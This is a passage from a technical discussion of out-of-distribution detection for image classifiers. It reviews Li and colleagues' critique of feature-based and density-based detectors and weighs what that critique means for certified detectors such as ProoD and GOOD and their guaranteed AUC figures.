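Li and colleagues also estimated how much information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both ID and OOD images and tested it on held-out images from the same sources. Even with features from a very large pretrained network, the classifier's AUC was more than 5 points below 100% on a difficult dataset. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, since a non-linear classifier might extract more from the same features. Ordinary detectors did worse because they have no OOD data to show which features matter. Choosing the best features for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

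Modelling the ID data directly, as density models do, has a related problem. Whether $x$ is OOD depends on the ratio of its density among OOD inputs to its density among ID inputs, and a model of the ID data estimates only the ID density. In one of their examples, ID and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with means 0 and 2, both with standard deviation 1. A perfect model of the ID density gives low scores to inputs far from 0 on either side and has an AUC of 85.5%. A badly wrong model centred far to the left gives scores that fall as $x$ increases, and its AUC is 92.1%.

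Part of this critique applies to certified detectors such as ProoD, which trains its classifier with outlier exposure. On most of Li and colleagues' benchmarks, outlier exposure improved the detection of new classes, but it also reduced classification accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of ID classes, such as noisy pictures or cartoons. For an application that needs to recognise such images, the lost accuracy may outweigh the better detection.

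The critique is less damaging to the certified numbers. A detector that does poorly on some datasets can do well on others, and clean AUCs on far-OOD images are often above 98%. A guaranteed AUC is computed on test images already known to be in- or out-of-distribution, so a high value proves that the score separates those images, whatever it was meant to measure. GOOD100's 98.1% for house numbers against CIFAR-10 therefore remains valid even if confidence is the wrong quantity in general. But certification can't help a score that fails on unaltered images, because the guaranteed AUC is never higher than the clean one. For the network that confused dogs with cats, no verifier could prove more than 53.7% for that feature-distance score.

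ProoD's discriminator, which never has to choose an ID label, is closer to what Li and colleagues recommend: estimating directly whether an input comes from a different distribution. They warn that training on examples of "anything else" works only if those examples resemble the later OOD inputs. A network trained to separate keyboards and porcupines from cups and skyscrapers also rejected bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice. ProoD's CIFAR-10 discriminator is similarly uneven, with a guaranteed AUC of 94.1% against LSUN scenes but only 46.7% against uniform noise.
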